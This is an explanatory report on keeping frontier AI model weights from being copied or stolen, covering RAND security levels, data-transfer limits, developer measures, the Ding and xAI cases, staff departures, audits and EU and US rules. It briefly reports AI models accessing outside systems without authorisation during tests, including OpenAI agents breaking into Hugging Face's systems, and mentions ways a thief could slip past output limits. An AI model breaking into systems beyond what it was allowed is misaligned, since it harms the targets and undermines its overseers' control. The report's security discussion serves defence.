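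| Limit on outgoing data | 2 TB (16-bit model) | 0.5 TB (4-bit model) | 0.2 TB (a tenth of the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB a day (invented) | 100 days | 25 days | 10 days |
| 50 GB a month | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 100 GB a year (5% of 2 TB) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 20 GB a year (1% of 2 TB) | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

The percentages come from examples by RAND, which suggests a limit of 5% a year for all connections at SL4, enforced by hardware such as a low-capacity cable, and 1% a year for the SL3 interface that runs any code. RAND advises calculating the limits from the model's 4-bit size, which would make both a quarter of those in the table.

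RAND also suggests giving each of up to 50 researchers a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. If all 50 used their full quota, they would take out 50 gigabytes a month, which is 30 times the 1% limit in the table. The two suggestions are incompatible for a model of this size, so the company would have to set a smaller quota or approve fewer people. The quota protects much better against a single dishonest researcher, who would need nearly 17 years to take a tenth of the model.

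Daily limits on outgoing network data delay copying and make it easier to notice, but they don't prevent it. A thief who stays just below the limit for months may still succeed, and someone who carries a drive out of the building avoids it. The limits also don't stop a researcher from making a second copy on the same cluster, because no data leaves. They do little to protect small models, because a 10-gigabyte model could leave in half a day under a limit of 20 gigabytes a day.

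Limits on outgoing data also restrict how many answers a company can send its customers. An answer of 750 words takes up about 5 kilobytes, so 20 gigabytes a day is enough for about 4 million answers, which may be too few for a popular service. The SL4 limit of 100 gigabytes a year allows only about 55,000 answers a day. RAND applies this limit to each protected set-up, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. The limit might be workable for a small group of machines, but not for a data centre with millions of customers.

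The company could exempt customers' answers from the limit and have a separate program check that they contain only ordinary text, but a thief who took over that program could disguise the weights as text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each side may be right about different systems, since a research server sends out far less data than a public chatbot.

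### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption leaves the weights readable in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a sealed area of the processor, whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read. In the arrangement RAND recommends at SL4, the sealed area generates the encryption key, never releases it, and runs only code that reviewers have checked and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer.

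RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI processors was not ready for everyday use and didn't protect against physical attacks. OpenAI also called it a promising way to protect weights in an older post on infrastructure. The reviewers remain a weak point because the sealed area will run any code they approve, even if it contains a hidden function that outputs the weights.

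In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that companies could now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design includes links that carry data in only one direction and components that engineers have mathematically proved correct. It also has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would suit a model that always does the same job, but not researchers who change their code every day.

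### What the developers say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says they include more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved programs, which helps keep out malicious software.

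Anthropic also limits how much data can leave the systems holding its weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to extract a model unnoticed. To set them up, the company had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it detect suspicious activity.

These measures resemble parts of SL3, but Anthropic does not describe an interface that would stop an employee with approved access from copying the files. Its list of controls is incomplete, so such an interface may exist. ASL-3 covers "basic insiders" but excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also said it still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them. People who make unofficial copies of weights for convenience are likely to use an exception if they can find one.

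Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026 and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), fewer people and programs now have permanent access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, which is stricter than limiting transfer speed because someone has to approve a connection before any data can leave. Anthropic did most of this work before it disclosed in July that its models had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation during tests.

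OpenAI's changes followed a more serious incident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for higher-capability models but didn't describe them. The company paused any internal work on Astra, its next model, that didn't meet the new requirements.

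According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company isolated programs that run untrusted code, cut more of its research systems off from the internet and reduced permanent access rights. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that a large training run had restarted after the new requirements were in place. OpenAI designed these changes mainly to contain its models, but they should also make it harder to send weights out, since blocked connections stop people as well as AI agents. They would not stop a researcher from duplicating a folder on the same cluster. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that OpenAI published further security guidelines on 18 November.

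Anthropic describes Google DeepMind's safety framework as broadly similar to its own. In frameworks of this kind, a company sets out which protections it intends to apply as its models become more capable. The similarity therefore gives little information about how Google DeepMind stores its weights or who can copy them.

Outsiders have checked only some of these claims. Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. It also holds several security certificates that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, but these assess how a company manages security in general. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic was still planning a METR review of its own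 incidents. None of these checks measures how well either company's limits on copying work in practice. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it needs to improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically" and lists preventing theft of its models as a priority.

### The cost to research

The most obvious objection to tight controls is that they slow research. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic prioritized security over other work, including research where necessary, and moved some researchers from training models to security and safeguards. It also delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which cites Axios.

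These burdens are real, but they come mostly from containing very capable models and rebuilding old systems. For example, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' behaviour takes about 20% as much computing as running them, but this monitoring is unrelated to who can copy a file. Neither company has said how much of the burden comes from its limits on copying.

Much of the delay from such limits probably comes from waiting for approval. If 300 researchers each need one temporary copy a week and lose a full working day waiting for it, the company loses 300 working days every week. If approval takes 15 minutes, it loses about nine. Nine days is a reasonable loss for protecting a model that cost many millions to train, but losing 300 would give researchers a good reason to complain.

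Researchers also need to look inside models. An engineer may want to compare a compressed model with the original layer by layer to find out why it gives strange answers. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, read and change values throughout the network. RAND acknowledges that popular software for both kinds of work gives users full access to the weights and so doesn't meet its SL3 rules. A company that followed those rules would have to modify or replace the tools, or move them into an isolated room.

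Staff can do some of this work without the real weights. An engineer can test a conversion script on a file of random numbers with the same layout. The file reveals the architecture but has none of the model's abilities. RAND's rules for research focus on large trained models, so researchers can also try out many ideas on small ones. To compare a compressed model with the original, a program on the server can calculate one difference score per layer and return only the scores, which take up a few kilobytes. Researchers then need the isolated room only for problems they can't solve in these ways.

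Strict rules may also encourage people to break them. If getting a copy takes a day, researchers have a reason to keep old copies in case they need them again, to share accounts, or to ask for more access than their work requires. A badly designed control could therefore increase the number of unofficial copies. RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely.

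Exceptions can make strict controls easier to work under. In an older post, OpenAI says that research sometimes requires exceptions to security rules, with other controls to compensate. This is sensible as long as each exception has an end date. Otherwise, the company accumulates exceptions that nobody remembers approving. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that implementing the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible, which is evidence against the claim that tight controls are unworkable. But this is the company's own assessment, and SL4 would require much greater sacrifices.

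Giving staff a fast, approved way to make temporary copies would remove much of the temptation to break the rules. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, once it had paused many of the programs on its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

Suppose an engineer needs a temporary 4-bit copy of a model for two days to investigate an error. She might fill in a short form with the version, the purpose and the end date, and a colleague on duty would answer within 15 minutes. The system would then create the copy on an approved server, encrypt it with a key used only for that copy, and add it to the register. She would work on it through a remote session, without downloading the file. After two days the system would destroy the key, unless a colleague had approved an extension. If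 she asked for a copy on her laptop, the system would refuse and offer the remote session instead.

The company should track how long staff wait for an approved copy. If the wait grows from 15 minutes in the first month to a day in the sixth, staff will go back to making unofficial copies. Approved copies add little risk if they last only two days, because the chance of a leak grows with the time a copy exists.

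## Personal accounts and departing staff

Even with good technical blocks, some files will reach employees' personal cloud accounts, where they are harder to recover than from a company laptop. The company can't search a personal account unless the employee agrees or a court orders it. Logging in with a password that the employee left on a work computer could be illegal.

Cloud storage programs usually synchronise a folder across all the account owner's devices, so one upload can put copies of a file on a home computer, an old laptop and the drive that backs them up. The owner may have forgotten that some of these devices are connected.

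When somebody resigns, the company can close their work account and collect their laptop, but their personal account may stay open for decades. At the invented leak rate of 5% a year used earlier for a laptop copy, a file that stays in an account for ten years has about a 40% chance of leaking.

### The Ding case

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets and alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) raised the alleged number of files to more than 1,000 and charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

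A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, evidently counts something different and gives a total of about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

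Reuters reports in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The seven theft counts stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

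On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that he must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

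The stolen material described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The charges don't mention weights.

The dates below come from the superseding indictment. They are allegations, and the jury did not have to agree on each one to convict.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading files to a personal account |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of these uploads |
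| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, from China, to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | Google has noticed the new upload. Ding says he wanted evidence of his own work and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns, giving 5 January as his last day |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he has presented a Chinese start-up to investors as its chief executive. It suspends his access, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |
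| 4 January 2024 | Google collects his laptop and phone |
| 13 January 2024 | The FBI searches both accounts under a warrant and finds the files in the first |

Google took 19 months to discover the first uploads, even though its network logged transfers to services such as Google Drive. Ding had changed the form of the files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. But investigators found the uploads in the log once they searched his history.

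They would probably have found them if they had run the same search on 8 December. The delay gave Ding time to make another copy. The trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had signed the statement that he had deleted everything.

The first account was on the cloud service of Google, the victim, but investigators still obtained a search warrant to examine its contents. A developer has even less chance of examining an employee's account on another company's service.

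### The xAI and Scale AI lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), it accused him of taking trade secrets about "cutting-edge AI technologies" to a new job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the alleged theft as xAI's "entire code base". These are xAI's accusations, and a temporary order in its favour does not settle whether they are true.

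Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) issued that order on 2 September 2025. It gave Li three business days to surrender his personal devices and online storage, such as Gmail, Google Drive and iCloud. Examiners then had up to 14 days to find and remove xAI's confidential information. While in force, the order also barred Li from any work on generative AI at OpenAI.

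Li's lawyer objected that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself, since a criminal investigation was also possible. A company that relies on the courts to recover its files should expect such disputes, and the files may stay where they are while the disputes last.

xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the case because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged its former employees to steal, or that they had used stolen secrets in their new jobs. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote. xAI amended its complaint, and she dismissed it again in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)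 reports that xAI may not amend it a second time, and that Lin did not accept that asking a new hire about past work amounts to encouraging theft.

The third dispute began in September 2025, when Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued a former employee and his new employer, Mercor. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents, including material about its customers. Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said publicly that the employee had old documents in a personal Google Drive, that Mercor had never opened them, and that it had offered to have him destroy them.

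These lawsuits, like the Ding case, involved code, designs and business documents. They show how staff can take confidential files through personal accounts, but none shows a theft of frontier weights. Frontier weights would be harder to take this way because of their size, but uploading a small research model of 10 gigabytes would look much like uploading a long video.

### What trade-secret law requires

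Under US law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. The weights of a closed frontier model clearly have that value, so a dispute would probably be about whether the owner's measures were reasonable.

In the Ding case, the US Department of Justice devoted seven paragraphs of the superseding indictment to Google's precautions, including guards, cameras, two-factor login, transfer logs, security training and limits on who could open sensitive files. Google's employment agreement also barred staff from keeping confidential material after they left. In its case against Li, xAI cited security certificates, background checks, training and encrypted devices, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*.

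The measures don't have to be perfect. The jury convicted Ding even though he got past Google's monitoring for more than a year. But the defence can use loose access as an argument. Ding's lawyers said many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae. The jury rejected that argument, but it might be more persuasive at a company that lets every researcher read its weights.

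A register of copies would help answer such an argument. Its entries show who could open each copy, for what purpose and until when, and the access records show that the company enforced those limits. The fingerprints also let the company tell a court exactly which model someone took. But if the register lists forty unofficial copies that nobody dealt with for a year, the other side could use it to persuade a jury that the company was careless.

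Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted* traces Lin's point about possession to a 2010 California ruling that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. The rule is sensible for most business secrets but awkward for owners of weights, because a stray copy may have spread by the time they can prove that someone has used it.

Proving use is also difficult. In its commentary *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this to be among the hardest questions in AI cases, since a stolen training method may leave no visible trace in a rival's product. Weights may be easier to trace, because the statistical tests described earlier could link a rival's fine-tuned model to the stolen original, provided a court lets the owner's experts examine the rival's files.

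Criminal law can apply before anyone sells a stolen secret or uses it in a product. The theft charges against Ding covered copying secrets without permission and possessing them while knowing they were stolen. Prosecutors also had to show that he intended to benefit someone other than Google and knew the theft would harm Google, but not that he had sold anything or built a product.

An engineer who uploads weights to finish work at home does not intend to steal them, and has probably committed neither a crime nor misappropriation. The company's claim on that copy therefore depends mainly on its contract with the engineer. Google's agreement, as the indictment describes it, dealt with copies that people keep after leaving. A contract for staff who work with weights could also ban weights from personal accounts at any time and require staff to report stray copies and help remove them.

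Courts are also slow, and the penalties may be modest. More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and Chhabria went above it because he considered it too lenient. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as calling Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal. Someone who expects to make millions from a stolen model may not be deterred by a year in prison.

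### When someone with access to weights leaves

California courts make it difficult to stop people from joining a rival merely because they know secrets. Mondaq notes that a 2002 ruling refused to assume that a former employee will inevitably disclose them, since this would turn an ordinary contract into a ban on competing. The company therefore has to concentrate on the files. The following steps would suit anyone who has been able to read weights:

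1. Block uploads to personal accounts from managed devices throughout their employment.
2. End their access to weights as soon as they give notice.
3. Review their past transfers.
4. Hold an exit interview.
5. Obtain a signed statement about any remaining copies.
6. Remove those copies under supervision.

Blocking a whole website is often too crude for the first step. Many people use the same storage service at home and at work, so the software has to check which account they have signed in to. It should cover code-hosting sites and email as well as cloud drives.

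Employees who lose access to weights when they resign can keep their email and calendar while they work out their notice period and hand over their work. The company should remove access to weights for everyone who resigns, including people who leave on excellent terms, so that it doesn't look like an accusation. This stops people from taking a last copy as a souvenir or work sample, but it won't stop a planned theft, because a careful thief copies the files before resigning, as Ding did.

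When someone leaves, the company has to disable their passwords, cancel their access tokens, reassign their entries in the register, and replace any encryption keys they could read. It also has to deal with any AI agents they set up. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a dispute in which a court had barred a former employee and his new company from using his old employer's information. In July 2026 a judge found that they had broken the order by continuing to run AI agents that were built with that information or could still access it.

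The review of transfers has to go back well beyond a person's last few months. Ding's main uploads ended nearly eight months before he resigned, so a check of his last 90 days would have found only the December upload. Reviewing years of a person's network activity would be slow and intrusive. It is more practical to review each time they read a weight file, because few people do that and each read involves a lot of data. The reviewer can then look for outgoing transfers in the days after each read.

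In the interview, specific questions work better than asking whether the person has any confidential material, because people who made a copy two years ago may remember it only when someone mentions the project. The interviewer can ask which cloud accounts they have used on a work device, whether they took a model home to test it, which of their devices synchronise, and whether they shared a link with anyone.

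The signed statement is the weakest step. Ding signed one saying he had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's information, while more than 1,000 files remained in his account. Signing still prompts honest people to look for copies, and a false statement makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. The statement is more useful if it names the accounts and devices the person searched and gives the company permission to check them.

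For the last step, a company can ask the person to agree to the kind of procedure that a judge ordered for xAI in the Li case. An outside examiner searches the named accounts and devices, records what is there and removes the company's files while the owner watches. The examiner can search for weights by file size, format and fingerprint, without needing to read messages or look at photographs. If the person refuses, the company can go to court.

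Suppose an engineer resigns on a Monday and loses her access to weights within the hour. Reviewers find that she read a 12-gigabyte research model 14 months ago and uploaded a file of the same size to a personal account that evening. On Wednesday she explains that she wanted to test it on her home computer. The account's history shows that the folder synchronised with that computer and that she never shared it. On Thursday she and an examiner remove the file from the account, its deleted-items folder, the computer and a backup drive. The company now knows where the copy went, which a signed statement alone would not have shown.

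### Why people should not delete the files themselves

Deleting weights as soon as someone finds them in a personal account ends one exposure, but it can destroy the information that shows whether there are others. The account's history may show when the file arrived, which devices downloaded it and whether anyone opened a shared link. Some services delete part of this history along with the file, so the company may never learn about a second copy, for example on a former flatmate's computer.

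Deleting the file without first recording a fingerprint leaves the security team unable to tell whether it was a small test model or a compressed version of the company's best one. The person who had the file also loses the chance to prove their good faith, since deleting evidence during a dispute can look like a cover-up.

Google's handling of Ding shows how deleting copied files can destroy evidence. If Ding had deleted everything before signing the statement, as he claimed in it, the contents of the first account would have been gone before Google knew that the account held its files. Google could still have found the uploads in its logs, but it would have had much less evidence to show a jury. Mercor similarly offered to have its employee destroy Scale's documents, but Scale could not then have checked what was in them or who had seen them.

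The safest course is to leave the file where it is, pause synchronisation and call the security team. If the file has a public link, the person should take a screenshot of the sharing settings and then switch the link off without waiting for the team, because strangers could be downloading the file.

The security team has to act quickly in return. The 14 days allowed in the Li order would be a long time to leave frontier weights in a personal account. An examiner can usually save the account's history and compute the file's fingerprint within a day, then delete the file. Unless the lawyers need the weights themselves as evidence, the examiner can keep only these records and avoid making another copy.

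### Punishment and honest mistakes

People will report accidental copies only if they expect reasonable treatment. Dismissing anyone who puts weights in a personal account shows that a company takes the rule seriously, but it also gives an engineer who did so by mistake a strong reason to keep quiet. The company may have no other way of finding out, because sweeps can't reach personal accounts.

Suppose staff accidentally put 20 copies of model weights in personal accounts each year. Suppose also that the copies they report last one day, and the rest last two years, until the account owners leave.

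| Policy | Copies a year | Share reported | Total time the copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict punishment | 20 | 25% | 10,955 days |
| No punishment for prompt reports | 20 | 75% | 3,665 days |
| No punishment, and twice as many mistakes | 40 | 75% | 7,330 days |

Leniency might make people careless, so the third row assumes twice as many mistakes. Even then, the copies exist for a third less time in total than under strict punishment. Mistakes would have to triple to cancel out the benefit. The reporting rates are guesses, so a company should track its own. A rise in reports after it introduces the policy is probably good news, at least at first.

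Leniency could cover anyone who reports a copy promptly, gives a truthful account and helps remove it, but hiding a copy, lying about it or passing it to somebody else should still have serious consequences. An engineer who knowingly breaks the rule to save time falls between these cases. The first time, the company might do better to find out why the approved route was too slow. If the engineer does it again after the company has fixed the problem, discipline is reasonable.

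The company should review earlier transfers after every report, even if its response is friendly and the report seems innocent. Ding's explanation on 8 December, that he wanted evidence of his own work, was one an honest employee might give. If the review is routine, it doesn't imply suspicion of anyone in particular.

### Privacy and whistleblowing

Reviews of this kind depend on logs, which reveal a lot about people. The US Department of Justice describes a Google database that combined the times and places of badge scans with login addresses and two-factor records, so that programs and analysts could look for suspicious activity. Such a system tracks where thousands of people are every day. It did not detect Ding's absence in December 2023, because he had arranged for it to look as though he was at his US office.

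To protect weights, the company needs to know who read a weight file, what large transfers left its devices, and whether files went to personal accounts. It seldom needs to know where people were or what their messages said. This suggests keeping records about weights for years, since Ding's first uploads were 19 months old when Google found them, and deleting general records of staff activity much sooner. The company should tell staff what it records. It can also require two people to approve any search of one person's history, which makes it harder for a manager to search for reasons to dismiss someone.

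Whistleblowers have more to fear from monitoring than most employees do. A researcher who believes the company is hiding a dangerous test result might send documents to a personal account before contacting a regulator. An alert about that upload would reveal the whistleblower's identity to the company. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage whistleblowing, especially if, like Google's, they require staff to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and use it only for the company's benefit.

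The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The company's agreements should explain this exception in plain language. Alerts about ordinary documents should go to a small team outside the employee's management, and that team should not try to find out whether someone has contacted a regulator.

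None of this requires an exception for weights. A whistleblower can usually make the case with test results, messages and a description of what the model did. A copy of the model in a personal account would add little to that case and could harm the people the whistleblower wants to protect. If a regulator needs the model itself, the whistleblower can supply its name or fingerprint, and the regulator can order the company to preserve it. The company might delete the weights before the order arrives, but the register and deletion records would then show that the version had existed and who approved its deletion.

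## Checking that the controls work and responding to a stray copy

Controls on copying can fail without anyone noticing. If a program that searches the company's laptops for copies crashes on half of them, it reports no copies there, just as it would if there were none. An auditor needs measures that would expose such a failure, and the security team needs a plan for copies that get out despite the controls.

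### Five measures an auditor could ask for

- **Entries verified in the last 30 days:** the share of open register entries whose fingerprint someone has recalculated in that time.
- **Unregistered copies per sweep:** the number of copies on disk that have no entry.
- **Time from discovery to removal:** the median and the longest time, counting cases that are still open.
- **People with direct read access:** everyone whose account could open a weight file, including administrators.
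- **Test files detected:** the share of deliberately planted files that the sweep finds.

An engineer can test the sweep without using real weights. She can fill a file with random numbers in the layout of a private model, add the file's fingerprint to the list that the sweep program uses, and hide the file where a real copy might turn up, such as on a laptop or in a backup image. To test whether the sweep recognises derived copies, she can list the fingerprint of a 16-bit file but hide only a 4-bit version of it. The people who run the sweep must not know where the test files are.

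The auditor can check the first measure by choosing 30 entries at random and watching someone recalculate their fingerprints. If a tenth of all entries were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss all the wrong ones about 4% of the time, compared with 35% for a sample of ten.

The following figures are invented. The company ran one sweep at the end of each quarter.

| Measure | April–June | July–September |
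|---|---|---|
| Entries verified in the last 30 days | 180 of 200 (90%) | 209 of 220 (95%) |
| Unregistered copies found | 24 | 12 |
| Median time to removal | 3 days | 2 days |
| Longest time to removal | 9 days | 41 days |
| People with direct read access | 34 | 31 |
| Test files detected | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A manager who looked only at the number of discoveries would conclude that staff were making fewer copies. But the sweep also found half as many test files as before. Dividing the copies found by the share of test files detected gives an estimate of how many copies there were:

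June: 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30

September: 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30

The number of copies probably hadn't changed. The company removed the 24 copies it found in June, which left about six, so staff must have made about 24 more over the summer. If the September sweep had found 16 test files again, the 12 copies it found would have implied a total of only 15, which would have been a real improvement.

The locations of the missed files can show what went wrong. Suppose ten test files were on servers and ten on laptops, and the September sweep found seven of the server files but only one of the laptop files. The sweep program has probably stopped working on most laptops, perhaps after an operating system update.

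Twenty test files give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding eight of them is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 64%, so the September total could be anywhere from 19 to 63. With 200 test files and the same 40% rate, the range for the total would narrow to about 25 to 36. Chance also affects how many real copies are found, which widens both ranges. The estimate assumes that real copies are about as easy to find as the test files, so it is worth comparing it with the estimate from two independent sweeps.

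The company shouldn't reward its security team for finding few stray copies, because the easiest way to find fewer is to search less. Targets for finding test files and removing stray copies quickly are harder to meet by doing less work.

### The assurance that the EU code asks for

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commit to checking access permissions at least every six months. They also commit to frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems on its behalf, and to regular security reviews by independent outsiders.

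A red team could start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to move a test file to a personal account. The company would learn which control stopped them, if any, and how long it took somebody to call about the attempt.

Signatories also carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the code doesn't define, to check their defences against insiders. In one possible test, somebody posing as a colleague asks an engineer for a quick copy of the weights outside the approved route. The engineer passes by refusing and reporting the request. Staff may resent such tests, so the company should tell them in advance that it runs them, and treat a failure as a reason for training.

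The code's definition of insider threats includes "accidental model leakage", so a company that tests only for theft would leave out some of the risks it has agreed to guard against.

The commitment to outside reviews has a large gap, because it applies only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company presumably judges that itself. The code also sets no pass mark for any of these checks. A company could fail a red-team exercise every month and still have done the red-teaming, although it would struggle to argue that its security was adequate.

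Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, a report on the model's risks and their security measures, including any available reports from outside security reviews. They must also assess in writing, at least once a year, whether they have followed their own safety framework. Quarterly figures like those above would make both documents easier to check.

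### The code's legal force

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act, the EU law behind it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) calls the code an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that haven't signed must show compliance by other means. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

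The AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office spent that year collecting information and discussing compliance with developers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

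The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Employees can report suspected violations through a secure tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

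For stray copies, the power to request documents may matter more than the fines. If the Commission asked for the register of copies and the results of the latest sweep, a developer with neither would have to explain how else it tracks its weights.

### The objection that the rules are too detailed

While the code was still in draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the draft's expectations for protecting stored weights "overly prescriptive". The paper argues from the point of view of model developers but doesn't identify which ones. It recommended that the code specify results instead of methods, distinguish between more and less risky files, and rely on technical standards such as ISO 27001 where possible. More broadly, it warned that detailed rules would lock in current practices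 while the technology kept changing.

The final code largely meets this objection. Samwald and colleagues list specific security measures, but a signatory may replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective, as long as it justifies the change in its report to the AI Office. It may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

The objection is strongest against technical details. For example, the code mentions storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, but a company with thousands of servers may have a better place for them. The objection is much weaker against the objective of accounting for every copy. Even if the rules specified only results, a company could hardly show that it had protected all its weights without knowing where they were, and an ISO 27001 certificate wouldn't be a substitute for knowing.

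### Three US state laws

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed share the same basic design, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the Illinois law also covers the security of unreleased weights.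 Because the clause includes "internal" parties, it covers an unofficial copy made by a company's own engineer as well as one made by a hacker.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Must describe how it secures unreleased weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Framework must list copies | No | No | No |
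| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois reporting deadline and penalties come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law.

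A developer could satisfy the clause on weights with a few paragraphs about encryption and access controls. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the state's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, so the office might later be able to ask for a list of copies.

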